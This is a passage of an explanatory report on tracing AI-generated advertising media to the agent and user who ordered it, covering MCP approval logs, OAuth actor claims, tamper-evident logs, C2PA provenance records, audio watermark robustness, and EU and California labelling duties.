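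By default, these events don't include the tool's inputs. They would show that the owner approved a call to the speech tool at 21:00, but not what words the voice would read. The transcript has the words, but its tool-call entries have no field for approval. An investigator would have to match the two records by user, tool and time. If the owner approved three readings within a minute, it might be impossible to tell which approval belonged to which script.

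A company can avoid this by setting its computers to include tool inputs in the events. The setting doesn't cover scheduled tasks in the cloud or Cowork sessions started in a browser or on a phone, which always send events without content. Overnight runs therefore have some of the least complete records.

Even a perfect match shows only that the owner pressed a button, not that the owner read the script first or that the founder agreed to it.

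### Tokens that name the agent

OAuth already has a way to put both parties into a token. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, defines a claim called `act`, short for "actor". A claim is a statement inside a token. The voice service might receive a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.voice.example",
  "aud": "https://voice.example/mcp",
  "sub": "roastery-owner",
  "scope": "speech:create",
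  "act": {
    "sub": "advertisement-agent-18"
  }
}
```

In the token, `iss` is the issuer, `aud` is the audience and `scope` is the permission. The top-level `sub`, or subject, is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the `sub` inside `act` is the party doing the work. The voice service could record both names with each order, and the scheduled greeting would have a different name in `act`.

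To get such a token, a client sends the authorization server one credential for the owner and one for the agent, and receives a combined token. The standard distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the new token names only the owner, not the agent.

`act` claims can also be nested. If the owner's assistant hands the job to a production studio's agent, the studio's agent appears in the outer `act` and the assistant in another `act` inside it. The voice service should base its access decision on the owner and the current actor, which is now the studio's agent. Earlier actors are recorded only as history.

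The standard lets developers decide what counts as an actor. If the `act` claim names only the assistant, it adds almost nothing to the information the voice service already has. Naming each run separates the advertisement from the greeting, but the authorization server then has to issue new tokens for every run. MCP's core rules don't require `act`, so the owner can't expect a media service to support it.

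The claim also can't prove that anyone approved a particular reading. The authorization server issues the token before the agent writes the script, and the agent can use the same token for many orders. To prove approval, the host would need to send separate evidence with the call, such as a signed statement that the owner approved a script with a certain hash.

### Proposals for agent identity

A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would use the `act` claim in an ordinary sign-in. The client would name the agent when it sent the user to the consent page, the user would approve that agent, and the token would identify both the user and the agent. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents,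 in a concept paper titled *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Neither document is a standard.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, propose a much larger change. Their Secure Model Context Protocol would give every user, agent, server and model a 32-character identity code from a shared registry. The two sides of a connection would check each other's credentials, and every tool call would then carry a "security context" with fields such as these:

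- `callChainId` identifies the whole task and stays the same across all agents and tools.
- `delegatorChain` lists who passed authority to whom, from the user to the agent making the call.
- `riskLevel` and `dataSensitivity` describe the call, so that a server can apply stricter rules to some calls than to others.

A policy engine would then allow the call, allow it with conditions or refuse it. One of the paper's example policies permits a sensitive action only if the risk is below medium and the chain contains a verified human. After running the tool, the server would return a signed result with a reference to the server's own log entry.

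For the advertisement, every service would record the same `callChainId`, and the voice service's entry would name both the owner and the agent. That would solve most of the problem of matching records. If the reseller and the model company also took part, their records could be linked to each other too.

But the design depends on competing companies agreeing on a registry and trusting whoever runs it. It would also send every service the user's identity and role, which a company that makes background music has little reason to know. A chain that begins with the owner shows where the agent's authority came from, but not that the owner saw this script.

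Hou and colleagues support the proposal with worked examples and a table that matches risks to controls. They don't report tests of how much it slows calls or how well it stops attacks. Adding it to existing MCP software is still on their roadmap.

| Record | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_id` and `started_by_user` | Deployed in Anthropic's cloud sessions for Enterprise customers | Names the agent and the person, inside the host's records |
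| Approval events | Deployed for Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans | Shows whether a person or a setting allowed a call |
| Trace identifier | Deployed in some MCP kits, optional | Connects records from different companies |
| `act` claim | OAuth standard, not required by MCP | Names the user and the actor in the token |
| IETF agent draft | Proposed | Lets the user approve a named agent |
| SMCP | Proposed | Carries identity, delegation and risk with every call |

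### Why a service may not know the reason for a call

Anthropic's directory policy limits what the voice service can record to help the founder. Under the policy, software "must not collect extraneous conversation data, even for logging purposes", and Anthropic also forbids listed software from extracting chat history or Claude's memory. Saving the conversation that led to each order, or adding an input called `reason` for the model to fill in, could conflict with these rules.

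The voice service needs the script and the voice, so it can reasonably log both. It doesn't need a record that the owner rejected the first draft and asked for "something more personal". A `reason` input is harder to judge because a short answer such as "radio advertisement" might be acceptable, but a model could easily fill the field with private details from the campaign notes, including the hotel deal.

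The rule applies only to software in the directory, so it doesn't cover media generators that users add as custom connectors. Privacy law still applies to these generators, and they receive only what the model puts in its tool calls. But the companies that would gain most from recording the reason for a call are often outside the directory.

Keeping the conversation only at the host is sensible, because if the voice, music, video and file services each stored it too, a thief could target five copies instead of one. But it makes investigations harder, because the explanation for a call may exist only at the host, where the owner could delete it.

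Trace identifiers raise a smaller version of the same problem. If the voice and music services receive the same 32-character identifier, they can compare logs and learn that they worked on the same job for the same customer, which MCP's isolation between servers would otherwise hide. Cole's proposal addresses this only with general advice to follow existing rules on handling data. A host could send each service a different identifier and keep a private list that connects them. An investigator would then need the host's help to match the services' logs, which seems acceptable, since the host already has the most complete record. Labels in `baggage` need more care, because a campaign name may reveal more than a random number does.

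### Who may see the joined record?

A joined record is more sensitive than any of its parts because it would put the script, the founder's voice, the prices and perhaps the hotel deal in one place. Anthropic doesn't mask passwords, web addresses or personal data in session transcripts, so the record could also contain a working download link.

Companies can restrict access to compliance data. Anthropic says only an organisation's Primary Owner can switch on its Compliance API, and that each key can have limited permissions. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that every request for this data creates a record that identifies the key used. OpenAI also logs requests to its compliance service.

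None of this helps the founder directly, because the founder isn't a customer of the host and may not be the voice service's customer for this order. In the EU, the founder can ask the roastery for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Elsewhere, the founder may have to rely on the owner's goodwill or a court order. The owner can answer the founder's questions by disclosing only the script, the time of the order and the approval event, and can keep the rest of the conversation private.

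### Would anyone notice a changed record?

The owner has a motive to alter the record, for example by deleting the prompt that asked for a personal endorsement. An export on the owner's computer is a file that anyone can edit.

Anthropic advises customers to save a hash of each exported record, along with its source, the search that produced it and the time. If someone later changes a word, the record no longer matches its hash. But a person who can edit the record can usually replace the hash too, so a copy of the hash has to be stored where that person can't access it.

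A hash chain also protects the order of the entries. Each entry's hash includes the one before it:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, followed by entry *n*)

Each entry in a hash-chained log includes the previous entry's hash, so if the owner changes the third of eight entries, the hashes of entries three to eight all change. Metere's admission system for MCP servers keeps a log that reveals tampering, and SMCP would have each server sign its entries. A chain alone doesn't reveal that someone has cut off the last few entries, because a shorter chain is still valid. The host can make such cuts detectable by regularly giving the latest hash to another company.

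These methods protect a record only once it exists, so a dishonest program could still report a false conversation from the start. Anthropic addresses one such case. If a program on the user's computer presents replies as Claude's earlier words and Anthropic can't match them to anything Claude produced, it labels them `client_asserted`. An export can also be incomplete without tampering, and Anthropic's lists include no total or checksum that would reveal a missing entry. Customers have to log where each export started and ended and how many records it contained.

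The best protection against tampering may be that different companies hold the records. If the voice service charged $1.20 at $0.40 per reading, but the host's transcript shows only two readings, one is missing from the transcript. To hide it, someone would have to change the transcript, the voice service's log and the bill. The owner can compare all three only while they still exist, and so should ask for copies as soon as the founder complains.

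## Can a finished file be traced to the agent and user who ordered it?

Company logs help only someone who knows which companies to ask. The founder who heard the advertisement on the radio may have only a phone recording of the broadcast. Without the conversation in which a file was ordered, an investigator can check the file for an attached signed record or a watermark hidden in its picture or sound, or ask a generating service to search its history. Signed records and watermarks usually identify a service or a model. Normally, only the service's history leads to an account.

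### Signed records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for signed provenance records, known as Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how a generator makes one. It writes a set of statements about the file, adds a hash of the file's content and signs the result. For the narration, the main statement might look like this:

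```json
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
  "when": "2027-03-02T21:00:14Z",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Voice Service", "version": "4.0" },
  "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

`action` is what happened to the file, `when` is the time, and `softwareAgent` is the program that did it. `digitalSourceType` shows that an AI model made the whole file. (The real value is a web address ending in that word.)

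The signature comes from the software vendor, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) points out, so it authenticates the voice company's tool and not the roastery. An optional field records how much a human oversaw the generation, with values such as `prompt_guided`. A voice service would struggle to fill in this field accurately because it receives the same tool call whether the owner or the agent wrote the script.

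A program verifies the record by checking its signature and comparing its hash with the file. This confirms that the statements belong to the file and that nobody has altered them, but not that the content is true, a limit that *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses. For example, the founder's false endorsement could have a valid record.

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip signed records from files, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A phone recording of a radio is a new file that never had a signed record. In a Washington Post test, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, none of eight social platforms kept the record on a video made with OpenAI's Sora. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the file.

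Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a broader test on 21 September 2026. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms and checked a day later for an automatic AI label. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) |
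| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Total | 36 of 59 (61%) |

All seven uploads made with Google's Gemini got a label. OpenAI's files also carried signed records. Instagram and X labeled them every time, but TikTok and YouTube never did, so a valid mark is evidently of little use on a platform that doesn't act on it.

Instagram may have improved quickly. Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Instagram had labelled only 15 of 105 AI images. But the two tests used different tools, and 17 files is a small sample.

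Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the posts where they could. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read. TikTok attached a new signed record for its own AI label, so a copy downloaded from TikTok may be traceable only to TikTok.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that is meant to go unnoticed. The generator can build it in while creating the file or add it afterwards, and a matching detector checks for it. Some watermarks show only that a certain company's tool made the file, while others carry a short message, such as an identifier.

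The pattern is part of the content, so it can survive when the file's metadata is lost. That probably explains why some marks survived uploading, since Google's verification tool looks for SynthID, a watermark that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in files from Gemini, OpenAI and the video company Runway. Their test covers the platforms' routine processing, but not heavy cropping or filming a screen.

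Audio researchers have tested more kinds of damage. *MARC* (2026) describes a watermark that a speech model adds as it generates audio. The detector read 97% of the watermark's bits correctly after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second, and 99% after compression at 16 kilobits per second with Opus, another common format.

Those figures are less reassuring for anyone who needs the whole message. If errors were independent, the chance of reading every bit would be:

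chance of a complete identifier = (share of bits read correctly)^(number of bits)

At 97% accuracy per bit, a 32-bit identifier would be recovered intact 38% of the time. A trace identifier of the kind MCP's documentation recommends has 128 bits and would be recovered intact about 2% of the time. Error correction can raise these odds, but it requires extra bits, and 25 seconds of speech can hold only a limited number.

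Neural codecs damage watermarks more than MP3 does. They compress sound with a neural network and then rebuild it, which can discard the watermark's faint pattern. *NeuMark* (2026) found that AudioSeal, an established audio watermark, performed well after ordinary processing but degraded severely after neural compression. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) lists AI noise removal as another threat, so an owner who cleans up the narration could accidentally damage its watermark.

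Newer watermarks survive neural codecs better. *MARC*'s detector still read between 95% and 99% of the bits after several neural codecs. For music, *MusicMark* (2026) found that a watermark built in during generation survived these codecs much better than most of those added afterwards. Speed changes still caused problems for every method in *NeuMark*'s tests, and editors make them routinely, for instance to fit 27 seconds of narration into 25.

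All these figures come from files that a computer processed directly. The founder's phone recording also includes the music under the narration and the effects of the room and the radio's loudspeaker on the sound, so its watermark could be much harder to read.

### Searching the service's own history

A service that keeps its output can compare a file someone has found with everything it has generated. It would store a fingerprint of each file, a compact summary of the sound or picture that stays similar after small changes. A hash would match only an exact copy, because re-encoding changes the file's bytes. C2PA's standard already allows something similar. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* describes how a watermark or fingerprint can help someone find a signed record stored elsewhere when the copy in the file has been lost.

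A match in the service's history could lead straight to the order, with its account, time and tool inputs. But large histories produce false matches:

expected false matches = files in the history × chance of a false match per file

If each of 100 million recordings had a one in 10 million chance of being a false match, the search would return ten wrong recordings on average. Limiting the search to a date range would remove most of them, but it wouldn't separate five readings of the same script in the same voice, which might all match.

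A simpler method works for speech and needs no fingerprint. The founder can write down the words heard on the radio, and the voice service can search its logged scripts for them. Noise and compression hardly matter as long as the words are audible. However, the service must have kept the script, and the founder still has to guess which service to ask.

### How Deezer finds AI music

Deezer, a music streaming service, identifies AI tracks without the generator's help by looking for characteristic traces that music models leave in their output. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and that they make up more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer detected over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026.

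Deezer labels these tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from search results before the end of 2026. Fraud is a large part of the reason. AI tracks account for 1–3% of streams, but up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Deezer pays no royalties on streams it finds were manipulated.

The method suits a platform whose uploaders may remove marks. It detects music from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and Deezer can add others if it has examples of their output. Deezer also says it has made progress on detecting music from generators it has no examples of.

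Wendel gives no error rate, which matters more as the consequences of a label grow. On a peak day, up to about 90,000 other tracks arrive alongside the AI ones. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 900 tracks by human musicians would drop out of recommendations that day, and some listeners would no longer find them in search.

Even a correct label shows only how the music was made. If the roastery released its 30-second track on Deezer, listeners could learn that it was AI-generated, but the label wouldn't identify the Suno account used to make it or the agent that ordered it.

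### The marks left in the finished advertisement

Suppose the four parts arrive with the marks below, and the owner joins them in an editing program that supports C2PA.

| Part | Marks on arrival | Entry in the editor's signed record | Watermark in the finished video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narration | Signed record and watermark | Listed with its own record | Probably readable, though music plays under it |
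| Music | Watermark | Listed, origin unknown | Uncertain, because speech covers most of it |
| Picture | Signed record and watermark | Listed with its own record | Uncertain after conversion to video |
| Clip | Signed record | Listed with its own record | None |

The editing program creates and signs a new record for the whole video, listing the four files as ingredients. It can mark the video `compositeSynthetic`, the C2PA value for a mixture in which AI made at least one element. C2PA allows an editor to declare that an ingredient without a record is AI-generated, but only if the editor knows this. The owner imported the music as an ordinary sound file, so the program cannot determine whether AI generated it.

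According to the final record, a certain editing program combined four files on 2 March. AI tools made three of them, and the fourth came from an unknown source. The record includes the names of the tools, but not the roastery, the agent, the founder or the owner's approval.

If the editing program doesn't support C2PA, the signed records disappear when the owner exports the video, and at most three watermarks remain. If the audio is played on the radio, only its two watermarks could survive. An investigator would then need a detector for each service. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* looked at 13 companies in August 2026, including ElevenLabs and Suno, and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Among the other six, only one company's detector recognised every image from its own generator.

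### Connecting a file to a tool call

The missing link needs three pieces, all of which exist separately:

1. The voice service gives each recording a random identifier and puts it in the signed record, the watermark or both. C2PA suggests custom fields for extra information of this sort.
2. In its private log, the service stores that identifier with the account, the tool call and the trace identifier. If the access token has an `act` claim, it stores the agent's name too.
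3. The host keeps the conversation under the same trace identifier.

The founder, or a court, could then give the identifier to the voice service and ask who ordered the recording. A reseller would add one more log to search, and the trace would fail if any of these companies had deleted its entry.

Putting the owner's name in the file would be simpler. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes embedding user-identifying information in generated content, for controlled tracing when someone misuses it. This may do little harm in a company's advertisement, which usually names the company anyway. C2PA records can also carry a separate identity statement, which the roastery could use to sign as the advertiser.

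The harm is much greater for someone who uses the same voice service to make an anonymous satire or describe an abusive employer. A name in a public file reaches everyone who downloads it, and the user can't take it back. In May 2026 a bill before the California Legislature included a notice to users that personal information in an exported file "cannot be retracted from copies already in circulation".

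Prompts carry a similar risk. C2PA's format can store the prompt that produced a file, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data. The roastery's prompt could mention the hotel deal.

A random identifier is safer because it can't be matched to a user without the service's log, but it has to be new for each file. If every recording from one account carried the same number, a stranger could connect the anonymous satire to the user's other work without asking the service. The trace identifier should stay out of the file for the same reason. With a new identifier for each file and a private log, the service can still trace a file if someone complains, but the user has to trust it to protect the log and refuse improper requests.

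### Labelling duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it is artificial. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July, did not change the substance of these duties. Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, according to ComplianceHub. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL notes.

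California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes SB 1000 made to it, which have been in force since 30 September. The law used to cover only generators with more than a million monthly users and now covers any that the public can use in California. Providers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden disclosure with the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier.

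That identifier could link a file to a tool call, although the law doesn't require a service to use it that way. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading the disclosure, which generally can't reveal personal information without the person's consent.

The disclosure has to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Signed metadata alone doesn't meet that standard, so most providers will probably need a watermark as well. In a statement published by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the bill's author conceded that some marking methods can't yet survive file compression or conversion.

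Neither law makes the agent responsible, because an agent isn't a legal person. For the advertisement, the duties probably fall as follows:

| Party | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Company that makes the generator | Mark the output | Embed the disclosure and offer a reading tool |
| Reseller | Mark the output, if it offers the generator under its own name | Keep the disclosure working, if it licenses the system |
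| Host company | None for media from another company's generator | None for media from another company's generator |
| Roastery | Disclose deepfakes | None under this law |

The EU's definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues' summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, it can include realistic objects such as consumer goods, even ones that don't exist but plausibly could. The founder's cloned voice very likely counts if listeners would take it for a real recording, and the picture of the coffee bag might count if customers would take it for a photograph.

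People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, but a business advertising its coffee isn't. The media services can't add the visible disclosure to the finished film because each handles only its own part. The duty remains with the roastery even if the agent also edits and publishes the film overnight, and the owner should check for the disclosure before it goes out.
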